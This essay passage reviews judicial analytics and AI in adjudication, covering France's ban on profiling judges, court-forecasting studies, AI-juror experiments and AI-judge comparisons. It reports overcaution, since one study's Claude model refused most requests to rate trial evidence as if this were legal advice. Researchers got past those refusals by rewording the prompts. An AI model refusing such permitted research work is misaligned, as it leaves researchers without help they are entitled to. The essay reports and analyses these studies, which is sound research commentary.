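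The union also argues that the statistics are misleading because they can make a presiding judge look lenient or severe for decisions made by a panel whose members change at almost every hearing. Jacques-Henri Stahl gave an example in a 2019 article reprinted in the Conseil d'Etat exam. The president of a chamber in an administrative court signs the chamber's orders rejecting inadmissible claims. A program that counted signatures would rate the president as stricter than his colleagues, even though signing those orders is part of his job. French judges also deliberate in secret, so outsiders can't tell who argued for what.

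### Differences the public cannot see

These objections are much weaker when one judge decides alone and cases reach judges more or less at random. In *Refugee Roulette* (2007), Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag found that Colombian asylum applicants in the Miami immigration court won 88 per cent of the time before one judge and 5 per cent before another. A gap that large is hard to explain by the merits of the cases. Some French judges also sit alone, including those who rule on the detention of foreigners, and a similar study that used their names would now be a crime.

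Supporters of judicial analytics want to find this kind of difference. Shefet (2020) notes in *Profiling of judges* that the profiles are meant to identify personal preferences and perhaps bias. In 2016, the French website SupraLegem published comparisons of administrative judges' rulings on deportation orders. In *Rapport Cadiet to Article 33*, pommedeterresautee, from the SupraLegem side, now writes that judges' names did not improve this kind of analysis and made misuse easier. Comparing judges requires some way to tell them apart, but readers need not see their names.

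The ban also leaves access to information about judges unequal. A lawyer who appears in the same court every week learns which judges are strict, and may tell her clients. Someone who represents himself cannot lawfully get the same information from published decisions. The ban would also be easier to enforce against a researcher who publishes a comparison of judges than against a law firm that runs one privately.

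The judges' union now wants published decisions to omit judges' names, as it says Luxembourg's do. Forteza and Belhamiti wrote in *Amendement N° CL721* (2018) that no European country masked judges' names. In the Ministère de la Justice's *Rapport sur l’évolution de l’open data des décisions de justice* (2025), a working group led by the retired judge Daniel Ludet almost unanimously supported masking them, and it proposed masking lawyers' names too. The group would also keep the criminal ban on profiling judges. Legal publishers and technology companies could still pay for licences to fuller versions of decisions.

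A criminal justice bill proposed masking judges' names, but in June 2026 deputies adopted amendments that deleted the article. *Amendement N° 26* (K/Bidi, Castor and colleagues, 2026) argued that well-funded private companies could rebuild the missing data while citizens and independent researchers could not. Another amendment, published by the Assemblée nationale, objected that French judges decide in the name of the people and should not do so anonymously. Masking would protect judges better than the 2019 ban does, because it also works against people who are willing to break the law. But it would make a French equivalent of the Miami court even harder to discover.

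### Forecasts of the US Supreme Court

The United States has no equivalent of Article 33, and forecasters there freely use judges' identities. *A General Approach for Predicting the Behavior of the Supreme Court of the United States* (Daniel Katz, Michael Bommarito and Josh Blackman, 2017) tested a program on decisions from 1816 to 2015. For each term, the program learned only from earlier terms. It used facts such as which justice was voting, what the case was about and which court it came from. It correctly predicted 70.2 per cent of some 28,000 case outcomes and 71.9 per cent of some 240,000 individual votes.

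In the last 35 terms of the study, the Supreme Court ruled against the lower court's decision in about 63 per cent of cases, so someone who knew nothing about a case could have been right that often by always guessing "reverse". Over the last century of the data, the program was nearly five percentage points more accurate than a baseline that guessed whichever outcome had recently been more common. That is a real achievement, but a much smaller one than a reader might assume from the program's 70 per cent accuracy.

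*DRAssist* (Pawar, Apte and colleagues, 2025) cites a higher score from earlier work. Guimerà and Sales-Pardo predicted 83 per cent of individual justices' votes, but they used the other eight justices' votes in the same case, which no lawyer has before the decision. The result mostly measures how closely the justices' votes are related.

### Predicting a decision from its own text

In *Predicting Judicial Decisions of the European Court of Human Rights* (2016), Nikolaos Aletras and colleagues reported 79 per cent accuracy on 584 cases. Their program looked for words and phrases associated with a finding that a state had violated the European Convention on Human Rights. They chose equal numbers of violations and non-violations, so always making the same guess would have scored 50 per cent. In practice, the court finds at least one violation in about 84 per cent of its judgments, so always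 guessing "violation" could score higher than 79 per cent on its normal run of judgments.

A more serious problem is that Aletras and colleagues took the program's input from the published judgments, leaving out the parts that announced the result. Judges write the facts section when they know, or largely know, how the case will end. They will probably describe a prisoner's bruises in detail if they conclude that the police beat him, and may write more about the gaps in his medical records if they reject his claim. Aletras and colleagues acknowledged that this text was a crude substitute for the applications people had sent to the court.

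In *Rethinking the Field of Automatic Prediction of Court Decisions* (2023), Masha Medvedeva, Martijn Wieling and Michel Vols reserve the word "forecasting" for work that uses only material available before the decision. They explain that many papers instead sort finished judgments by outcome, using text the judges wrote after deciding, and that some only locate the place where the judgment states the result. Medvedeva and Pauline McBride later surveyed more than 150 papers on predicting judgments and concluded that only about 7 per cent actually predicted court decisions.

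In 2020, the same three researchers had also found that their own program averaged 75 per cent accuracy on human rights cases when they mixed cases from different years. When it learned from older cases and predicted newer ones, its accuracy was only 58 to 68 per cent, compared with about 50 per cent for guessing. A lawyer always needs the second kind of prediction, because her client's case comes after the ones in the data.

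The researchers also gave the program only the judges' surnames, and it still predicted 65 per cent of outcomes correctly. The judge elected from the country being sued normally sits on the case, so a surname can reveal the country. The program may therefore have learned which states usually lose, and little about the judges themselves. French legislators could cite the result as evidence that names are worth protecting, but this explanation would weaken their argument.

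### What language models have added

Language models make court forecasts harder to test because their training data may include the outcomes. A model trained on news reports of a ruling can reproduce the result and appear to have forecast it. A fair test requires cases decided after the training data end and documents filed before the decision.

Adam Unikowsky, a lawyer who argues before the U.S. Supreme Court, ran an informal test in 2024. He gave the briefs in 37 cases to Anthropic's AI model Claude 3 Opus and asked it to decide them. It agreed with the justices in 27, or 73 per cent. Guessing "reverse" every time would be right about 63 per cent of the time, and with only 37 cases, the ten-point difference could easily be luck.

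Newer studies have larger samples but seldom test forecasting in the strict sense. Nigam and colleagues (2025), in *NyayaAnumana & INLegalLlama*, collected more than 700,000 Indian cases and reported a score of about 90 per cent on a measure that combines false alarms and missed cases. The program worked from judgments with the decision removed, so Medvedeva's objection applies. The score also can't be compared directly with the accuracy of always guessing the most common outcome.

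Pawar and colleagues asked three language models to name the stronger party in decided cases about Indian car insurance and internet domain names. They present the answers as help for a human decision-maker. The domain-name cases came from the World Intellectual Property Organization, where trademark owners win the great majority of decided domain-name disputes. A model that always picked the trademark owner would therefore score well on a representative sample of those cases.

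Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Civil Court Simulation with Large Language Models*, simulated 100 Chinese civil cases. Language models played the judge, claimant and defendant through five stages of a trial. The model playing the judge then wrote a judgment, and another model compared it with the real one. Since these judgments can divide liability and money in many ways, there was no single most common outcome to guess. The study compared the simulation with a model that wrote a judgment directly from the facts.

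In the main test, the simulated trial raised the overall score only from 5.11 to 5.19, and the part of the score for reaching the real court's conclusion fell slightly. Two other models' scores rose more, one from 4.68 to 5.03. The materials included facts that the real court had established, so the simulation skipped much of the fact-finder's work.

None of these studies tried to forecast jury verdicts in criminal trials. Newer models may well forecast court decisions much better than the older programs did, but high scores on finished judgments cannot prove this.

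### Fifty convictions that nobody could identify

Suppose a company builds a system far more accurate than any of these. It correctly predicts 90 per cent of 1,000 jury verdicts, and wrongly predicts conviction as often as acquittal. A state then replaces jury trials with the system's forecasts for the next 1,000 criminal cases. If the system is as accurate as before, the state will convict 50 people whom a jury would have acquitted and acquit 50 whom a jury would have convicted.

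Suppose juries would convict 700 of 1,000 defendants and free the other 300. A system that convicts people by forecasting jury verdicts might convict 650 of the 700 and 50 of the 300. It would also produce 700 convictions, so the totals would not reveal its errors. One in six of the people whom a jury would have freed would be convicted, and nobody could identify them because no jury had heard their cases. Under *Sullivan v. Louisiana*, an American court could not enter any of the 700 convictions, including the 650 that the system forecast correctly.

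A system that convicted everyone, without looking at any evidence, would match 70 per cent of the verdicts. That is 20 points better than a coin toss, which is half the 40-point advantage of the company's system.

The state could check the system by sending a random 100 of the 1,000 cases to real juries. It would find about ten mismatches, which would confirm that the system was still as accurate as advertised. But the other 900 cases would include about 45 convictions that a jury would not have returned, and those defendants could fairly ask why their cases had not been among the 100 sent to juries.

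Juries make mistakes too, so some of the 50 may be guilty. A supporter of the system could add that it matches juries more often than professional judges do. For *The American Jury* (1966), Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel asked judges how they would have decided some 3,500 criminal trials, and the judges agreed with the jury in about 78 per cent. When they disagreed, the judge would usually have convicted. This is a good argument against treating 90 per cent as a poor score. But a judge, unlike the system, hears the witnesses, and a defendant in a serious American case normally gets a judge's verdict only by giving up his right to a jury.

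The 90 per cent figure would also be less reliable than it looks, because most cases never reach a verdict. George Priest and Benjamin Klein argued in *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation* (1984) that parties tend to settle when the result is obvious and go to trial when it is uncertain. Verdicts therefore come from an unusual group of cases. If the state applied a system trained on verdicts to everyone charged, many of those people would be unlike the people in its data, and nobody would know its error rate for them.

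Without jury trials, the system would also have no new verdicts to learn from. A 2018 report to the French justice minister, which the Conseil d'Etat exam quotes, warned that such systems can repeat errors in past decisions and become outdated when the law changes. It also warned that forecasts could influence the decisions they were meant to predict. If judges began to follow the system, its measured accuracy would rise towards 100 per cent even if its forecasts were bad.

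The CEPEJ, a Council of Europe body on court efficiency, accepts that AI analysis of past decisions might make civil rulings more predictable, but it advises the greatest caution in criminal cases.

### Holmes, Hart and the judge who predicts himself

Some lawyers have thought that law consists of predictions. In *The Path of the Law* (1897), Oliver Wendell Holmes, then a Massachusetts judge, defined it as "the prophecies of what the courts will do in fact, and nothing more pretentious". He asked his audience to imagine a bad man who cares nothing for morality and only wants to avoid prison or damages. Such a man pays his lawyer to tell him what the courts are likely to do. On this view, a good enough forecast of court decisions would be a statement of the law. Holmes also predicted that the future of legal study belonged to "the man of statistics".

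H. L. A. Hart, an Oxford legal philosopher, argued in *The Concept of Law* (1961) that predictions of court rulings cannot describe the law as a judge sees it. A judge who must decide whether a pretend gun counts as a threat of force cannot find the answer by predicting her own decision. She needs a reason for her decision, and she treats the legal rule as that reason. Outsiders can predict her rulings partly because she and other judges use rules in this way.

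Hart compared the judge to the scorer in a game. The scorer's ruling is final, but he is supposed to follow the scoring rule and can get it wrong. If the score were whatever he announced, the players would be playing a different game. On Hart's account, a court can likewise misapply the law, which is harder to explain if the law is only a prediction of what the court will do.

One defense of Holmes is that he was describing a lawyer's work, and forecasts can still be useful to lawyers even if Hart is right. Judges sometimes predict as well. Since *Erie Railroad Co. v. Tompkins* (1938), federal judges have had to apply state law in many disputes between citizens of different states. If the state's highest court has not ruled on a question, the federal judge tries to predict how it would rule. But she is predicting another court's ruling, and that court can later correct her. Many states also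 let her send it the question directly. The method works because a final court decides the question without predicting its own ruling.

### AI agents that follow a forecast

*Law-Following AI* (2025), by Cullen O'Keefe, Ketan Ramakrishnan, Janna Tay and Christoph Winter, proposes another use for legal predictions. It argues that AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision) in high-stakes settings such as government should refuse to break important laws, even when the people they work for tell them to. Because the law is often unclear, an agent needs some way to judge whether an action is legal, and one option is to forecast how a court would rule.

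An AI agent that forecasts court rulings to guide its own actions is closer to Holmes's lawyer than to a machine judge. Suppose a landlord's agent considers changing the locks on a tenant who owes rent, but refuses because it forecasts that a court would find this illegal. The court has lost no power, and if the agent forecasts wrongly and changes the locks, the tenant can still sue. Hart's objection does not apply, because the agent is predicting somebody else's decision.

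Even with accurate forecasts of court decisions, somebody has to choose how much legal risk an AI agent may take. An agent that acts whenever a court would probably approve might take 10,000 actions that each have a 10 per cent chance of being illegal, and about 1,000 of them would be illegal. An agent that refuses at the slightest doubt would turn down much lawful work. The choice matters more for software than for a single lawyer, because thousands of copies of an agent may follow the same threshold.

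The agent would also depend on human courts for things that forecasting cannot provide. It has only its own side's account of the facts, while a court can hear the tenant say that she paid in cash. When a new question arises, there may be no past rulings to predict from, and a court has to give the first answer. Courts also change their minds. An agent in 1940 that relied on past decisions would have treated racially segregated state schools as lawful, and would have had no reason to stop until the Supreme Court decided *Brown v. Board of Education* in 1954.

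## The Chapel Hill mock trial and tests of AI jurors

A simulated juror reads the evidence, gives a verdict with reasons and can argue with other simulated jurors, whereas a court forecast only has to give the likely outcome. On 24 October 2025, law students at the University of North Carolina in Chapel Hill held a mock robbery trial before three AI jurors. All three voted to acquit, although a judge had convicted the teenager in the real case on which the trial was based.

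### A real case with invented names

Joseph Kennedy, a law professor at the university, had defended that teenager through the school's Juvenile Justice Clinic. UNC School of Law's *AI Jury Finds Teen Not Guilty in Mock Trial* (2025) describes the version of the case he wrote for the experiment. The defendant, Henry Justus, was a 17-year-old Black student at a high school where one student in ten was Black. Another Black student had demanded money from Victor Fehler, who was white and 15. The prosecution argued that Justus had helped the other student by standing behind Fehler and staring at him.

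Fehler testified that he would have had a chance to run away if Justus had not been there. Justus testified that he had never moved towards Fehler and knew nothing about a robbery. Being present at a crime does not make someone an accomplice, so the verdict depended on whether Justus had shared the other student's intent.

The students did not follow a script. Rolando Rodriguez, a data librarian, arranged for software to transcribe their speech and send it to ChatGPT, Claude and Grok during the trial. Kennedy presided under an imaginary 2035 statute that allowed AI juries, and relied on it to reject a defence motion claiming a right to an "impartial and human jury".

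ChatGPT first leaned towards conviction because Fehler had identified Justus immediately and consistently. Claude favoured acquittal, and Grok described itself as "torn". After several rounds of discussion, all three concluded that the prosecution had not proved shared intent. Kennedy then told the audience that the real judge had convicted quickly and that the state's Court of Appeals had upheld the decision.

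### What one staged trial can show

The trial showed that three chatbots could follow live testimony as text, apply a legal definition and change position after an exchange of arguments. Whether they reached the right verdict could not be determined, because nobody in the room knew for certain what the real teenager had intended, and the students' testimony differed from what the real judge had heard.

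The trial also did not compare an AI jury with a human one. In *McKeiver v. Pennsylvania* (1971), which included cases from North Carolina, the U.S. Supreme Court held that juvenile courts need not use juries, and North Carolina judges decide these cases alone. The appeal judges did not retry the case either. UNC School of Law contrasts the acquittal with "consistent human convictions", but it reports only one conviction, along with Kennedy's opinion that the case would produce a guilty verdict "a number of times".

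A language model can also give different answers to the same question, so a single trial doesn't show how often this panel would acquit. Kennedy's team could test how stable the verdict was, and whether race affected it, by running the saved transcript 200 times and then 200 more with a white defendant. These runs would not show whether the verdict was correct.

Two professors criticised the idea at a panel afterwards. Eisha Jain, who teaches law, called it "absolutely dystopian". She said that real jurors talk about their own lives, including how they made judgments at 15, and that none of this appeared in the AI deliberation. Such experience could help a juror decide whether a teenager's stare was a threat, though it could also lead a juror to see a large Black teenager as menacing when he was only standing there. Jain also doubted that an AI deliberation would cover jury nullification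 or why this was a criminal case at all.

Matthew Kotzen, who chairs the philosophy department, questioned whether the models could apply a standard of proof. The standard assumes that a juror has some picture of what happened and is more or less sure of it. Kotzen thinks it is unsettled whether a language model has anything like a belief about the world. He noticed that models had reported confidence scores of about 0.55 while calling themselves undecided. If 0.55 was the probability of guilt, the verdict should have been not guilty. The score might also have been confidence in whichever verdict the model was leaning towards, and a court could not use it without knowing which of the two it measured.

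Kennedy opposes AI jurors in criminal cases because he thinks people want and need other people to judge them when their liberty is at stake. But he also asked the audience to compare an AI trial with a plea bargain, which is what most defendants get. That comparison is a strong argument for offering AI trials to defendants who insist they are innocent but cannot risk a jury. It is weaker if prosecutors respond to cheaper trials by offering smaller discounts for guilty pleas.

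### How often judges and juries agree

Human juries also disagree with judges, which makes an AI jury's disagreement with a judge less striking. In Kalven and Zeisel's study, the judge agreed with the jury in about 78 per cent of trials. In another 19 per cent the judge would have convicted someone the jury acquitted, and in only 3 per cent the judge would have acquitted someone the jury convicted. When the two disagreed, then, the jury was usually more lenient, and twelve residents of Chapel Hill might well have acquitted Justus too.

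Judges and juries agreed in 78 per cent of cases partly because both usually convict. The judges would have convicted about 83 per cent of the defendants, and the juries convicted about 67 per cent. If each had given verdicts at random at those rates, they would still have agreed about 61 per cent of the time.

Theodore Eisenberg and colleagues partly repeated the study in *Judge-Jury Agreement in Criminal Cases* (2005), using more than 300 trials from four parts of the United States. Judges and juries again agreed in about three-quarters of cases. Judges were more willing than juries to convict on evidence of medium strength, which suggested to the researchers that judges require less proof.

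These figures do not tell us how often either was right. Suppose that judges and juries are each correct with probability *a*, and that their mistakes are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = *a*² + (1 − *a*)²

If judges and juries are equally accurate and make their mistakes independently, an agreement rate of 78 per cent implies that each is right about 87 per cent of the time. But a jury that was always right and a judge who was right 78 per cent of the time would produce the same rate. If judges and juries tend to make the same mistakes, perhaps because both trust a confident eyewitness, their accuracy could be lower than 87 per cent. In *Estimating the Accuracy of Jury Verdicts* (2007), Bruce Spencer applied a more careful version of this reasoning to data from the same four places and estimated that the juries were right in at most 87 per cent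 of cases.

An AI juror that closely matches human verdicts could therefore repeat human mistakes. Even so, most researchers have tested AI jurors by comparing them with people, because they can get human answers but usually do not know the correct ones.

### Three models and 1,200 people

Harrington and Stillwell made the most direct comparison. They first asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 to invent realistic panels of jurors, but the results included a 102-year-old marine biologist who also worked as a DJ, and Michael Scott, the manager in the television comedy *The Office*. In early tests, Claude refused most requests, apparently because it treated rating evidence as legal advice, and Gemini sometimes returned nothing. Several small changes, such as replacing "juror" with "participant", prevented most refusals.

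The researchers then recruited about 1,200 adults eligible to serve on federal juries. Each read about a joint robbery trial of two men, George and William, and was told to believe a statement George had made to the police. They rated from 0 to 10 how much more likely they were to find William guilty because of the statement.

Each participant saw one of four versions. In the first, George named William as his partner. In the second, he said "the other person", and in the third, a blank replaced the name. In the fourth, he described a conversation in the car on the way to the crime, and William's own testimony later implied that he had been in the car.

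These differences matter in American courts. In *Bruton v. United States* (1968), the Supreme Court held that prosecutors in a joint trial may not use one defendant's confession that names the other if the one who confessed does not testify, even if the judge tells jurors to ignore the confession when they consider the other defendant. In *Samia v. United States* (2023), the Court allowed a confession that used "other person" in place of the name, where the judge gave jurors a similar instruction.

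Harrington and Stillwell gave the same scenarios to GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5. For each human participant, they asked each model to answer as a juror of the same sex, ethnicity, political affiliation, income and education. They measured the difference between the two ratings as an absolute error, to see how far off the model was, and as a signed error, to see whether it leaned in one direction. If one participant answers 7 and the model answers 4, the absolute error is 3 and the signed error is −3. If the next participant answers 3 and the model answers 6, the absolute error is 3 and the signed error is +3. The average absolute error over both people is 3, but the average signed error is zero because the two differences cancel.

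| | Mean absolute error | Mean signed error |
|---|---|---|
| Human participants, compared with their own average | 2.03 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.52 | −0.04 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 2.93 | +0.81 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.36 | −2.34 |

GPT-4.1 made sizeable errors in both directions that nearly cancelled out. Gemini tended to rate the confession as more incriminating than people did, while Claude rated it as much less incriminating.

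A program that ignored the profiles and always gave the human average would have had an absolute error of 2.03, lower than that of all three models. That is a demanding benchmark for imitating one person, because two people usually differ from each other by more than they differ from the average. If the ratings followed a bell curve, two randomly chosen participants would differ by about 2.9 points. By that measure, GPT-4.1 came closer to a typical participant than another participant would have, and Gemini came about as close. This does not make either model a good imitation of a jury, because a model can keep its error down by giving similar answers for every profile, while real jurors disagree.

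### Where the errors came from

Nearly all of Claude's underrating came from the two versions that hid William's name. Its average ratings for those versions were below 2 at every level of education, while the human averages were around 6. On the other two versions, Claude and the participants both averaged between about 5 and 6. Claude often wrote in its explanations that George had not identified William. The participants had apparently worked out that "the other person" was probably the man on trial with him.

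A judge who consulted Claude about the wording in *Samia* would therefore have got the answer that removing the name removes most of the harm, which favours the prosecution. The human ratings suggest that it removes very little. They do not settle the legal question, because the participants did not receive the instruction that a real judge would give.

The differences between demographic groups were smaller. GPT-4.1's absolute error ranged from 2.44 for Asian jurors to 2.65 for Hispanic jurors. Claude's was 3.69 for people earning under $25,000 and 3.10 for people with graduate degrees. Gemini overrated the evidence by 1.21 points when it imitated Hispanic jurors and by 0.73 when it imitated white ones. No model consistently favoured one political party.

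Harrington and Stillwell argue that the models often replaced individual judgment with stereotypes, but their figures give this only limited support. Claude underrated the evidence by 2.36 points for white jurors, 2.44 for Black jurors and 1.96 for Hispanic jurors, so there is no clear pattern of treating minorities differently. They report in one passage that Gemini's Republican jurors gave much higher ratings than its Democratic jurors, and in a later passage that they gave slightly lower ones.

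The researchers also found that GPT-4.1 gave a rating of 9 for all 46 simulated Black jurors who read the version naming William. They take this as a sign that identity determined the answer. But the model also gave a 9 for everyone in two middle-income brackets and everyone whose education had ended with a high school diploma. It may have given a 9 for nearly everybody who read that version, in which case the profiles had little effect.

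In the last part of the study, Harrington and Stillwell tried to build a better simulator. They fine-tuned Mistral-7B, a small model that anyone can download, by training it further on their participants' answers. Its ratings were then statistically consistent with the human ones on several questions, and for some groups the reported error fell from 40 per cent to less than 10 per cent. However, they tested the model on the same answers they had trained it on, so the improvement does not show how it would rate a fifth confession, let alone a different kind of evidence. They plan to collect more than 5,000 responses and keep some back for testing.

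### A sexual assault case judged 2,304 times

*LLMs as Jurors* (Sun, Zappalà and colleagues, 2025) came closer to a whole trial by using an eight-page transcript of a fictional sexual assault case. The transcript came from a 2023 experiment by Fraser, Pica and Pozzulo, who had tested it on 752 people. The defendant was Black or white, and a landscaper or a dentist. He faced one accuser or five, and the report came 5, 20 or 35 years after the alleged assault. Together these variations made 24 versions of the transcript, which were otherwise identical.

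GPT-4o, GPT-o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each judged every version 32 times, giving 2,304 responses in total. Each response gave a probability of guilt from 0 to 100 and a verdict. The effects on verdicts appear below as odds ratios, where the odds are the number of guilty verdicts divided by the number of not-guilty verdicts. A ratio of 1 means the factor made no difference.

| Comparison | Odds ratio for a guilty verdict, AI models | Human mock jurors |
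|---|---|---|
| White defendant rather than Black | 1.58 | Also harsher on the white defendant |
| Dentist rather than landscaper | 1.25 | No robust effect |
| Five accusers rather than one | 18.16 | Also harsher with five |
| Report after 5 years rather than 35 | 1.60 | No robust effect |

Like the human participants, the models treated white defendants more harshly, but they also showed effects of status and delay that people had not reliably shown. The status effect depended on how the researchers asked. The models were harsher on the dentist across the separate trials, but GPT-o1 rated the landscaper as more likely to be guilty when it was given the two versions side by side. A developer who checked for bias only with direct comparisons could therefore miss what the model does in an ordinary case.

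Sun and colleagues also count the effect of five accusers as a bias, which is more debatable. Five independent accounts of similar assaults are a reason to take each one more seriously, and federal courts often admit evidence of other sexual assaults in such cases. Whether the effect was too large depends on how likely it was that the accusers had influenced one another.

The models gave an average probability of guilt of about 64 per cent, compared with 59 per cent for people, yet returned guilty verdicts only 21 per cent of the time, compared with 49 per cent. They seem to have required more certainty than people did before convicting, as the criminal standard arguably demands. But conviction rates varied greatly between models. In the study's regression tables, Claude's odds of convicting were only one or two per cent of GPT-o1's, which means that Claude hardly ever convicted, while the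 other two models did so in roughly three cases out of ten.

The models' ratings varied much less than people's, with standard deviations between about 3 and 12 points, compared with 22 to 32 for the human participants. Sun and colleagues see a possible benefit in this consistency. But asking one model the same question 32 times is more like asking one person repeatedly than asking 32 people. Claude's ratings varied least, partly because changes in the evidence barely affected them.

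To find out why the models reacted as they did, the researchers had them answer nine questions before each verdict. One asked how personally ashamed they felt of the accused's behaviour, though it is unclear what a program's answer to that measures. Another asked whether trauma makes memories stronger or weaker. The more strongly a model endorsed the view that traumatic memories last, the more a long delay lowered its estimate of guilt, the opposite of what one would expect. A model's stated beliefs may therefore be poor predictors of how it will judge a case.

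### JuryBench and newer models

In *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?*, Wu (2026) tested newer models on a much larger set of cases. Wu, a researcher at Bosch, built JuryBench from 500 invented American criminal cases, each meant to be hard to decide. GPT-5.4 wrote the cases and twelve juror profiles, whose political views ranged from strongly conservative to strongly liberal. A practising lawyer checked the cases and sent 67 back for rewriting. Twenty models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, then played each juror, with and without an emotional statement from the defendant. A legal expert had rated the severity of each possible verdict on a scale from 0 for not guilty to 15.

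The defendant's statement left between 68 and 86 per cent of verdicts unchanged, depending on the model, but 15 of the 20 models gave harsher verdicts on average after it. Some simulated jurors treated remorse as an admission, and others thought an emotional speech did not fit the evidence. Simulated conservative jurors gave more severe verdicts than liberal ones, and most models were more lenient after a statement if the defendant's background suited the juror's politics.

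The test's design partly explains the political results. One model wrote profiles meant to signal an ideology, and the instructions told the models that their background "may affect" their decision. Both encouraged the models to make conservative jurors harsh and liberal jurors lenient. Some research on real jurors finds a difference in the same direction, but it does not show that the models got the size of the difference right.

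Wu also gave 25 of the cases to twelve Americans without legal training. The defendant's statement made them slightly harsher too, by 0.29 points on average. On the same cases, the models ranged from 0.50 points more lenient to 0.92 points harsher. GPT-5.5 became 0.65 points harsher and Claude Opus 4.6 became 0.87 points harsher, so some of the newest models tested were further from the average human shift than several cheaper ones. Twelve people are too few to rank the models with any confidence. Nearly all of them placed themselves near the political centre, so Wu could not use their answers to test the results on ideology.

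The paper compares the models' unchanged verdicts with a "famous rule", which it attributes to Kalven and Zeisel, that about 80 per cent of jurors make up their minds after the opening statements. Zeisel had rejected that claim in 1988 in the article *A Jury Hoax*. The models' match with the rule is therefore not evidence that they resemble human jurors.

JuryBench also leaves out deliberation. Deliberation may change the verdict in few real trials, since Kalven and Zeisel found that the majority on a jury's first ballot prevailed about nine times out of ten. It matters more in close cases, which JuryBench was designed to include. Experiments with human mock juries have found that evenly split groups usually end in acquittal. ChatGPT's change of position at Chapel Hill fits that pattern, but one trial cannot establish that AI juries share it.

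### Preparing a case, advising a judge and deciding

Lawyers already pay people to sit through practice trials, and a simulated panel costs far less. Sun and colleagues suggest using simulated "shadow juries" to test arguments before a trial. If a simulated juror's output includes the objection that Daniel Reed's sister never explained how she remembered the date, his lawyer can check the transcript and ask her about it. The objection is useful whether or not real jurors would have noticed the gap.

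A numerical prediction is harder to check. A lawyer who learns that 70 of 100 simulated jurors would convict Reed may advise him to accept a plea deal, but none of these studies shows that such a percentage matches what real juries do. Harrington and Stillwell name one company, JuryLab, whose tool predicts jurors' decisions from their facial expressions but has not been tested against representative data on jurors. Using simulations to choose jurors would also carry a legal risk. *Batson v. Kentucky* (1986) and later decisions bar lawyers from rejecting jurors because of their race or sex, and a simulator that takes both as inputs could lead a lawyer to do so.

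Judges could use simulated jurors for a different purpose, to help predict how a "reasonable juror" would understand a piece of evidence. They often have to decide this, and a mistake can affect every later case that follows the ruling. The confession study shows how useful good information could be, but that information came from a survey of people. A court would need a similar survey to check a model's answer to a new question, and it could then rely on the survey instead.

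Making an AI imitate human jurors more accurately does not necessarily make it fit to decide cases, because it may also reproduce their prejudices. A lawyer preparing for trial wants a simulator with those prejudices, since the real jury may have them, but a defendant wants a fact-finder without them. If a model treats white defendants more harshly, as people did in the 2023 experiment, it is a more accurate simulator but a worse juror. Claude's refusal to infer that William was "the other person" increased its error as a simulator, but some defence lawyers would call it proper caution.

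To test how well an AI juror decides facts, researchers would need cases in which they know what happened. Psychologists have created such cases for human jurors. In a 1979 experiment by Gary Wells, Rod Lindsay and Tamara Ferguson, people saw a staged theft, tried to identify the thief and then answered questions as if in court. Mock jurors who watched the questioning believed mistaken witnesses about as often as accurate ones. An AI juror that could tell the two apart would have an advantage over people, but none of these studies of AI jurors tested for it.

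## The Chicago experiments comparing AI with federal judges

Researchers who test AI jurors usually do not know the right verdict. Eric Posner, a law professor at the University of Chicago, and his co-author Shivam Saran avoided this problem by giving language models the facts and asking them questions of law that federal judges had already answered in earlier experiments. The results therefore show how models apply the law to facts they are given, but not whether they could tell if an alibi witness was lying.

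### A war-crimes appeal in four versions

For their first study, Posner and Saran (*Judge AI*, 2025) reused an experiment that Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn had run with 31 American federal judges. Each judge decided an appeal based on a real case from the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. According to Norton and Rapoport's *I'll Be the Judge of That!* (2025), the judges and the AI model received the facts, the lawyers' briefs, and summaries of the statute and the lower court's opinion.

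Spamann and Klöhn varied whether the materials portrayed the defendant sympathetically or unsympathetically, and whether the lower court's decision agreed or conflicted with precedent (earlier rulings on the same legal question). This 2 × 2 design produced four versions of the case, and each judge saw one. The researchers could measure the effect of sympathy by comparing all the judges who had the sympathetic defendant with all those who had the unsympathetic one, and could do the same for precedent. A judge who simply applied the law would respond to precedent and ignore the defendant's character.

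The federal judges' decisions depended on whether the defendant was sympathetic. Precedent had no clear effect, although the judges' written reasons discussed it and hardly mentioned the defendant's character. Law students given the same case followed precedent and were not moved by sympathy. Posner and Saran also tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, which decided much as the students had. They called it a formalist judge, meaning one that decides by the stated legal rule alone, regardless of sympathy or fairness in the particular case.

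Tech.co's *Study* reports that GPT-4o followed precedent in more than 90 per cent of cases and the students did so in 85 per cent. It also reports that a sympathetic defendant swayed the judges 65 per cent of the time. This cannot mean that 65 per cent of the judges changed their minds, because none of them saw both defendants. With about 15 judges for each defendant, one vote changes the result by six or seven percentage points, so the size of the sympathy effect is uncertain.

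Sympathy did not affect GPT-4o's decisions in this appeal, but other legally irrelevant facts may affect its decisions in other cases. It was one of the three models in the sexual assault experiment described earlier, where a defendant's race and occupation affected the AI verdicts.

### Prompts that did not work

Posner and Saran then tried to make GPT-4o decide more like the judges. They asked it to predict how a panel of judges would rule, and told it to consider sympathy. It sometimes acknowledged the sympathetic facts but dismissed them as legally irrelevant.

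*The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making*, a summary of the study written by Claude and lightly edited by Posner and Saran, describes these attempts. It concludes that the formalism is "deeply embedded" in the model's architecture. This goes further than the evidence, because the failed prompts show only that those instructions were not enough. A developer might still change the behaviour with more training. Claude also suggested that such a system could be valuable where emotion might cloud a judge's decision, but Posner and Saran added in brackets that they doubted there were many such cases.

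### A car accident and two possible answers

The second study, *Silicon Formalism* (2026), compared GPT-5 with 61 federal judges who had taken part in an experiment by Daniel Klerman and Spamann. The experiment used a case in which a driver gives a friend a lift and injures him in an accident in Kansas or Nebraska. The lawsuit is in Wyoming or South Dakota, and the judge must decide whether Kansas or Nebraska law applies, which is known as a choice-of-law question.

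In such cases, Wyoming has a rule that judges apply the law of the place where the accident happened. South Dakota has a standard, under which judges apply the law of the state with the most significant relationship to the dispute, considering where the accident happened, where the people involved live and where their relationship is centred. If a driver and passenger who are neighbours in Nebraska crash a mile inside Kansas, a Wyoming judge would simply apply Kansas law, while a South Dakota judge would have to decide how much it matters that both live in Nebraska.

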